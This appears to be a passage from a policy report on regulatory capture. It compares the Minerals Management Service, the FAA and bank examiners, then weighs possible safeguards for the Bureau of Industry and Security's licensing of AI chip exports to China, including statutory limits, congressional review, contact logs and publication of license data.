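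### The agency that collected the oil money

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments, approved their drilling plans and inspected their rigs. By 2010 it was bringing in about $13 billion a year, roughly 95 percent of the Interior Department's revenue, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010).

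Some of its problems were plain misconduct. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted gifts from energy companies and had used drugs and had sex with the companies' staff (Associated Press, 2026). Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that several officials had gone to prison for breaking conflict-of-interest laws (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*).

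The agency also lacked expertise. When senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the effort to contain the 2010 spill, both said they would hire a major oil company, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010).

That spill began in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also concluded that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often pushed the agency to put drilling ahead of safety.

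The commission's best evidence concerns two rules. Under several administrations, the agency tried to make companies run a documented safety management system covering their contractors. The industry objected, and the agency did not adopt the requirement until September 2010, five months after the explosion. The agency also proposed requiring companies to report more accident data, but dropped the proposal when the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

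This case comes the closest of those here to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the companies opposed specific rules, the government gave way, and the commission named their opposition as the reason. However, nobody can show that either rule would have prevented the blowout.

It is less clear that collecting royalties caused the trouble. The revenue staff already worked in a separate division. The reporting rule never got past the White House budget office, and probably wouldn't have even if another agency had collected the money. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* emphasizes the political and social pressure for more offshore development that built up before the spill. If voters and both parties wanted more drilling, the agency was partly doing what elected officials asked of it.

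A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar split the agency into three parts for leasing, safety and revenue. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission's chairmen thought this didn't go far enough, because the leasing and safety offices still answered to the same senior official. They wanted an independent safety agency within the department.

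The separation of leasing from safety lasted about 15 years. On July 10, 2026, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* recombined the two but left revenue collection separate. Officials argued that reviews of the disaster had blamed the companies' operations more than the old agency's structure. They were right about the blowout, but they left out what the commission wrote about the agency's mixed duties. Senior lawmakers had already asked for an investigation of the merger (Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Seven weeks after the order, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that the new agency's acting director was leaving for that company. The job change doesn't show that he had favored Halliburton, but such a move makes people wonder whether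 he did.

The 25 percent charge on H200s gives the government a similar but much smaller interest in Nvidia's sales. The oil payments were about 0.6 percent of federal revenue in 2010, more than ten times the share the chip charge might bring in. BIS doesn't collect the charge, so its position is more like that of the safety office after 2010.

The chip charge is worse than oil royalties in one respect. A safe well yields the same royalties as a dangerous one, so a government can want both oil money and safety. The chip controls exist to limit China's computing power, but the government earns money from the charge only by letting more computing power reach China.

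### Firms, resources or mission?

| Regulator | Firms it oversaw | Shortage of staff or expertise | Aim that competed with strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | One US maker of large airliners | Yes | Getting Boeing's planes approved and delivered |
| New York Fed | A handful of giant banks | Less obvious | Good relations with the banks |
| State bank examiners | Thousands of mostly small banks | Yes, in some states | Local lending and jobs |
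| Minerals Management Service | Dozens of oil companies | Yes | Revenue and more drilling |

The number of firms explains the least about why regulators were lenient. The regulators in the table oversaw anywhere from one company to thousands, and all of them were lenient at times. The rotation study is stronger evidence than the table because it also includes stricter regulators. State and federal examiners rated the same banks differently, so the number of banks can't explain the difference.

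Limited resources explain more, since the FAA could not have checked the MAX without Boeing, and the inspectors who would have hired an oil company were being honest about what their agency could do. But resources played only a limited role in the rotation study, and a shortage of them doesn't explain why FAA managers overruled engineers the agency already had.

The mixed mission probably explains most of the capture, if that mission includes what an agency's superiors want as well as what its founding law requires. Until 1996 the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote, but FAA managers were still siding with Boeing 20 years later. At the Minerals Management Service, much of the pressure to drill came from outside the agency, so splitting it up could remove only part of the problem. BIS is part of a department that promotes American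 exports, and it answers to a president who wants Nvidia to succeed.

A mandate to both promote and regulate an industry is more dangerous when the industry has few firms. When one company makes all of a country's large airliners, or most of its AI chips, officials can easily treat that company's success as the national interest.

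## Which safeguards could keep the regulator independent?

A safeguard that protects only inspectors will achieve little if the main danger comes from superiors who want the regulated company to succeed. The safeguards that might have changed the H200 decision restrict what BIS's leaders and the president can do on their own. Most of the cheaper safeguards only make it easier to find out afterward what officials did.

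### Limits written into law

Congress could set chip limits itself instead of leaving them to BIS. Of the possible safeguards, this one would have been the most likely to change President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. If in 2024 Congress had banned sales to China of any AI chip above 4,800 TPP, the main threshold BIS set in 2023, Trump would have needed a new law to allow the sales, and he and Jensen Huang would have had no government share of the revenue to negotiate.

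Nvidia can lobby Congress too, and it probably helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the last defense bill. But companies can stop a bill much more easily than they can pass one. If a limit is only a BIS rule, Nvidia gets what it wants when officials loosen the rule and Congress does nothing, whereas loosening a limit set by law requires both chambers to act.

However, fixed numbers go out of date quickly. BIS chose the 4,800 limit mainly with data centers in mind, but the limit also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. Chip designers can also find ways to stay under a limit, as Nvidia did in 2022. BIS took a year to respond, and Congress might have taken longer.

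A law could reduce this problem by letting BIS tighten the limit at any time but allowing only Congress to loosen it. The law could also tie the limit to the best American chips. A limit set at a tenth of the B200's TPP would be 3,600, which would allow the H20 and exclude the H200. The limit would rise automatically as faster chips replaced the B200 as the benchmark.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress could also review licenses one at a time. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act for this purpose on December 19, 2025, 11 days after Trump announced the H200 sales. U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* would put the license requirement itself into law, so BIS couldn't drop it as it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. As introduced, the bill had a simple procedure:

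1. BIS decides that it wants to license the export of a chip at least as capable as the H20, the threshold reported in Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The buyer is in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under the Maduro government.
2. The Commerce Department sends Congress the proposed license. It must also certify that the exports won't reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
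3. Congress has 30 days to review the license.
4. BIS can issue the license unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval within the 30 days.

The last step is a weak safeguard. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, and a president whose own officials approved the license would normally veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

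FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, points out that Congress has used the same process for arms sales since 1976. Congress has never blocked a sale with such a resolution. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. He had also avoided the waiting period by declaring an emergency.

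Congressional reviews of arms sales have some effect, because presidents sometimes change or delay a sale when they expect a fight over it. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, members of Congress would have learned before the approvals that BIS meant to let Alibaba and Tencent buy H200s. Trump would probably have approved the sales anyway, but he would have had to defend them buyer by buyer.

Under provisions of the Export Control Reform Act printed with the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, the president must already notify two congressional committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the export regulations and explain the reasons. This duty doesn't cover individual licenses, and it arguably doesn't cover press releases such as the one about the AI Diffusion Rule.

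Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate defense bill in July 2026. According to WBIW, it would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months and forbid blanket approvals of exports. Before licensing less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that the sales would not divert factory capacity or help unauthorized users reach the chips remotely. The 18-month period would partly address the problem of aging limits because Congress would have to reconsider the ban, but companies could also plan their lobbying around that date.

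*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and AMD were both pressing the administration to remove or soften the measures. Huang's resignation then changed the politics. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving toward a consensus on limiting chip exports to China (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, The Korea Times, 2026). Faisal reports that the package now headed for the defense bill keeps both the ban and a 30-day window to block other licenses. The package was not yet law on December 4.

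Banks describes the bill as writing Trump's existing controls into law, and those controls already allow H200 sales to China. If the H200 decision was weak capture, the bill would be a limited remedy, because it would guard against the next such decision but leave this one in place. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted by Lawfare, thinks the H200 rule's safeguards won't keep the chips from China's military, and that the only sensible policy is to sell China no AI chips.

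### Sign-off by several departments

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy already review license applications, but Kessler reportedly told staff to approve some H200 exports over other departments' objections. Congress could require all three departments to agree in writing before BIS issues a license for an advanced chip. Nvidia would then have to persuade Commerce and three departments that have no duty to promote exports.

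Requiring more departments to approve each license blocks more harmful licenses but also more sound ones. Suppose each department would wrongly approve 30 percent of harmful licenses and wrongly refuse 10 percent of sound ones. If the four departments made their mistakes independently, together they would approve fewer than 1 percent of harmful licenses (0.3^4) but refuse about a third of sound ones (1 − 0.9^4). In practice their decisions would be far from independent, because all four secretaries work for the president. If he has already promised the sale, requiring four approvals adds little protection over requiring one.

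Delay has led some officials to want a single licensing agency instead of several. The Obama administration's reform plans included one for exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020), although the administration never made a specific proposal for it. A single agency would be faster, but a company would only have to win over one office.

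Requiring agreement only for decisions that loosen a control would avoid much of the damage from delay. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns that smugglers have moved to a new country, it needs to act within days. The November 2026 rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the new license requirement after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to BIS. Consultation is a sensible standard for tightening a rule, but it would be too low for approving 75,000 H200s. Requiring agreement would still slow the government when it needs to loosen a control quickly, for instance to settle a dispute in which China is withholding rare earth metals.

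### Engineers and tests that companies don't control

BIS could hire more of its own chip engineers so it wouldn't have to ask Nvidia what is technically possible. Twenty engineers at $400,000 each a year would cost $8 million, or only about 3 percent of the agency's budget. But federal pay rules would make it hard to offer that much, and Nvidia could still offer more.

Engineers would have helped most with the Chip Security Act. In the summer of 2025, a small government team with some H100s and a few servers could have tested the timed signal and published the results. The trade association could still have raised fair questions about how the system would work worldwide, but members of Congress wouldn't have had to choose between its doubts and the sponsors' assurances. Such a team would have made little difference in the H200 case, because no one disputed that chip's speed.

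Outside testing works only if the tester is independent of the company, which depends largely on who chooses and pays the tester. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment on this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those hired by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

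BIS could copy this for the laboratory test of H200s and, more usefully, for location checks under the Chip Security Act. Chipmakers would pay into a fund, and BIS would choose the inspector for each data center at random. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeated measurements. Verifying a Chinese cloud firm's customer list is also harder than repeating a pollution measurement.

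### Records of contacts with companies

A contact-log rule would require officials to record every conversation with a company about a license, rule or investigation, and to publish the date, participants and subject soon afterward. The White House office that reviews major draft regulations already publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders.

BIS has few duties to disclose private contacts. The general law on agency procedure requires officials who decide certain formal cases to put private contacts about those cases on the public record, but the U.S. Code exempts nearly all of BIS's work from this requirement.

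A log might have discouraged Tim Teter from calling Kessler about the Megaspeed investigation. If he had still called, Congress would have known about it in 2025, and the two sides would have less to dispute about what Kessler said. But a log at BIS would have missed Huang's private calls with Trump, as well as Nvidia's contacts with the Treasury and the National Security Council, which directed the writing of the November rule. A useful log would have to cover every office that takes part in chip decisions, but Congress has limited power to make a president log his phone calls.

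Logs also take up staff time, and they may discourage useful tips. A distributor who suspects a rival of smuggling might not call if his name will appear online two weeks later. BIS could delay publishing log entries about investigations but give them to congressional committees immediately.

### Limits on changing sides

Federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, and permanently bars all officials from representing a company on a specific matter they handled. It doesn't stop them from taking a job at a company they regulated and advising it behind the scenes. Congress could extend the one-year ban to two or three years and make it cover paid advice.

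Studies of bank regulators and patent examiners support different conclusions about whether to impose a long ban on industry jobs for departing officials. Such a ban would also make it harder for the Bureau of Industry and Security to hire the engineers it needs, because few people in their thirties would accept a job at a government salary if it kept them out of their own industry afterward.

A better rule might apply only to officials who decide individual licenses, whose work most resembles that of patent examiners. BIS could also review the recent decisions of anyone who leaves for a company it licenses. These limits would mainly guard against future problems, since no decision in the chip cases is known to have depended on an official's hope of a job.

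### Money that doesn't depend on approvals

BIS already has the most important financial protection, because Congress sets its budget and the 25 percent charge on H200s goes to the Treasury. But a future president or Congress might let the agency keep some of the money. Congress could forbid this in advance at no cost.

If Congress wanted industry to pay for enforcement, a small levy on all AI chip sales would be safer than a share of the 25 percent charge on licensed sales to China. A levy of 0.05 percent on Nvidia's recent sales would raise about $230 million a year, roughly BIS's whole budget. If BIS stopped $2.4 billion of quarterly sales to China, revenue from the levy would fall by $1.2 million, while revenue from the 25 percent charge could fall by $600 million. Levy revenue would still rise and fall with Nvidia's total sales, so Congress would do best to send it to the Treasury and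 set BIS's budget separately.

A bigger step would be to bar the government from owning shares in any company whose exports BIS licenses. This would rule out the stake in Nvidia that Trump has considered. Congress would also have to decide what to do with the roughly 10 percent stake in Intel that the government took in August 2025. The levy and the ban probably wouldn't have changed the H200 decision, since revenue doesn't seem to have been the main reason for it.

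### Publishing license data

The public can't judge whether BIS favors a company without knowing what BIS has approved. The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to withhold license applications, licenses and information about its decisions unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing them is in the national interest. Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore have published the China approvals at any time by making that determination.

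BIS must, however, give the information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction over export controls if the committee's chairman or senior minority member asks. The committee and its members can't disclose anything a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. A minority member can therefore find out about a questionable license but can't tell voters without the committee's agreement.

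Mast used this exception on November 19, 2026, to release the records showing that BIS had approved more than 879,000 chips for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. It attributes the release to the chairman's own authority and mentions no vote, although the law leaves the decision to the full committee. Perhaps no vote was needed because the restriction covers only what companies submit in confidence, which may not include BIS's own totals.

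The release quickly gave critics specifics to argue about. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that McGuire told Reuters it was astonishing that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That percentage is correct for approvals, but the records don't show what companies shipped. Kessler had told Congress in July that very few chips had shipped, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia replied that the approvals had strict conditions and limited volumes.

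Publishing shipments along with approvals would prevent that confusion. BIS could release both every quarter, listing the buyer, chip type and quantity, after a delay of perhaps three months. The public would then have seen the first H200 approvals by the summer of 2026. Instead, the data came out half a year after the last approvals it covered, and only because a scandal had made the chairman's party willing to embarrass its own administration.

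Companies can fairly object that the data would tell AMD and Huawei who is buying from Nvidia. Chinese officials could also use it to press particular companies to buy Chinese chips, although they already hold up imports and presumably know who ordered them. Leaving out prices and technical details would withhold most of what a rival could use.

### Giving an outside group full access

In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite proposed bringing a public-interest group into the relationship between the regulator and the company. The group would have three powers:

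- It could see all the information the regulator has.
- It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It could sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

In a factory, the group might be the workers' elected safety representatives. A regulator that wanted to ignore a violation would have to hide it from people who had the same files and could bring a case themselves. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency would no longer have private information that it could conceal in return for a reward.

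The company could win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite required that the group be replaceable. Other groups must be able to compete for its position, so that a rival can expose it and take over if it becomes too friendly with the company. The company would then have to win over every group that could plausibly replace it, which could cost more than complying with the rule.

A group with these powers would have seen both the January 2026 draft of the ByteDance license and the final version. It could have reported whether BIS weakened the customer checks that Nvidia objected to, which is one of the most important open questions about the H200. It might also have asked in 2025 why work on Megaspeed had stopped.

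The proposal is harder to apply to chips than to factories. Workers know when a machine is dangerous and have a direct interest in fixing it, but no comparable group suffers when H100s reach China. The role would probably go to think tanks and advocacy groups, which have their own donors and causes. Their staff would need security clearances, and the government could remove a critic by revoking their clearance. A zealous group could also sue over minor paperwork mistakes and make companies less willing to report problems. Congress could reduce these risks by giving the group access and a seat at negotiations but no power to sue, and by having a bipartisan committee choose it for a fixed term.

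The minority party's right to see license files is a weak version of the same idea. The party's senior committee member has a motive to look for favoritism, and voters can replace the committee's members. Letting the senior member publish a summary of the files after giving BIS 30 days to object would cost almost nothing and require no new organization.

### What public comments contribute

Ordinary rulemaking already gives outsiders a smaller role. An agency publishes a draft rule, anyone can comment, and the agency must consider the comments. Some scholars worry that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material, a form of influence called information capture.

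In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, released in November, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its results against comments they had marked up by hand. Then they compared how much evidence different kinds of commenters cited, adjusting for comment length.

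Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, compared with nearly ten for a university. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their associations.

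Companies were also no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Over half of all commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for about 55 percent of these citations. Advocacy groups and other civil society organizations were the largest category among the 38, followed by businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that any risk of information capture through comments comes from a few organizations of several kinds rather than from industry as a whole. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal carries a similar risk, since an advocacy group with full access might rely heavily on its own research.

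The results count against the idea that companies dominate the written record with evidence, but they reveal little about who gets the rules they want. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed a rule, and they cite earlier research in which businesses had more influence than other commenters on final rules. A company may also have facts that nobody can cite, such as how well its chips' secret keys resist tampering, and it could explain these to officials in a meeting without citing evidence in a written comment.

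For chips, the larger problem is that BIS doesn't have to take comments before a rule takes effect. Congress could require it to publish a draft of any rule that loosens a chip control and wait 60 days. Under that requirement, outside experts would have had two months to examine the H200 rule, including its reliance on companies' own sales records. Trump had already announced that he would allow the sales, so comments would probably have improved the conditions without stopping the sales.

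### Private governance bodies

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests relying less on a central regulator. The government would authorize several private bodies to set safety and security standards for developers of the most advanced AI models and to certify developers that met the standards. Developers could choose whether to take part, but those that were certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models.

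Dean Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and would be a poor political choice. Several private bodies could try different standards and compete on cost and methods. He also thinks rules should apply to whole companies instead of individual models, because a model can change every week. The small number of leading developers makes this practical without a large expansion of government. Sastry and colleagues make a similar point about chips.

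His proposal covers AI software, but BIS could try something similar for data centers abroad. Private bodies would certify that a Malaysian cloud firm knows its customers, and BIS would let certified firms receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS, a small agency, would then have to supervise a few certifiers instead of hundreds of data centers.

Private bodies can be captured too, and perhaps more easily than a government agency, because the companies they judge are also their customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage securities while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. The risk is greater when there are few firms to certify. If three certifiers share six large cloud firms equally, a certifier loses half its income when one client leaves for a more lenient rival.

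Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the certifiers. The scheme is therefore only as independent as the officials in charge, who could ignore a lax certifier just as they could ignore a lax exporter. For chips, assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would address the problem more directly than having them compete for clients, but it would also remove much of the competition that Ball values.

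### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Channel it closes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits written into law | Private bargaining over a particular chip | Numbers age quickly, and Congress is slow to update them | Would very likely have stopped the H200 sales |
| Congressional review of licenses | Approvals that Congress learns of too late | A 30-day wait for each license | Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way |
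| Sign-off by several departments | Lobbying of a single agency | Delays, and refusal of some sound licenses | Kessler reportedly overrode objections; weak against a president |
| Government engineers and independent tests | Company control of technical facts | Salaries and laboratories | Strong results in Gujarat; would have helped with location checks |
| Contact logs | Undisclosed meetings and calls | Staff time, and fewer tips | Little direct evidence; would have clarified the Megaspeed dispute |
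| Limits on job moves | Hope of a future job | Harder recruitment | Bank and patent studies point in different directions |
| Funding that doesn't depend on approvals | Financial interest in sales | Gives up a source of money for enforcement | BIS's budget already has this protection; unlikely to have changed the H200 decision |
| Publication of license data | Favors that nobody can see | Some loss of business secrets | The November 2026 release exposed approvals months late |
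| A replaceable outside group with full access | Concealment by the agency | Security clearances, and possibly excessive zeal | Mostly theory; could have shown whether BIS weakened the ByteDance license |
| Draft rules open to comment | Private drafting with companies | About two months' delay | Businesses cite the least evidence of any organizations; effect on AI rules unknown |
| Private certifiers | Reliance on one central regulator | Certifiers depend on the firms they judge | Untested for chips; credit ratings are a bad precedent |
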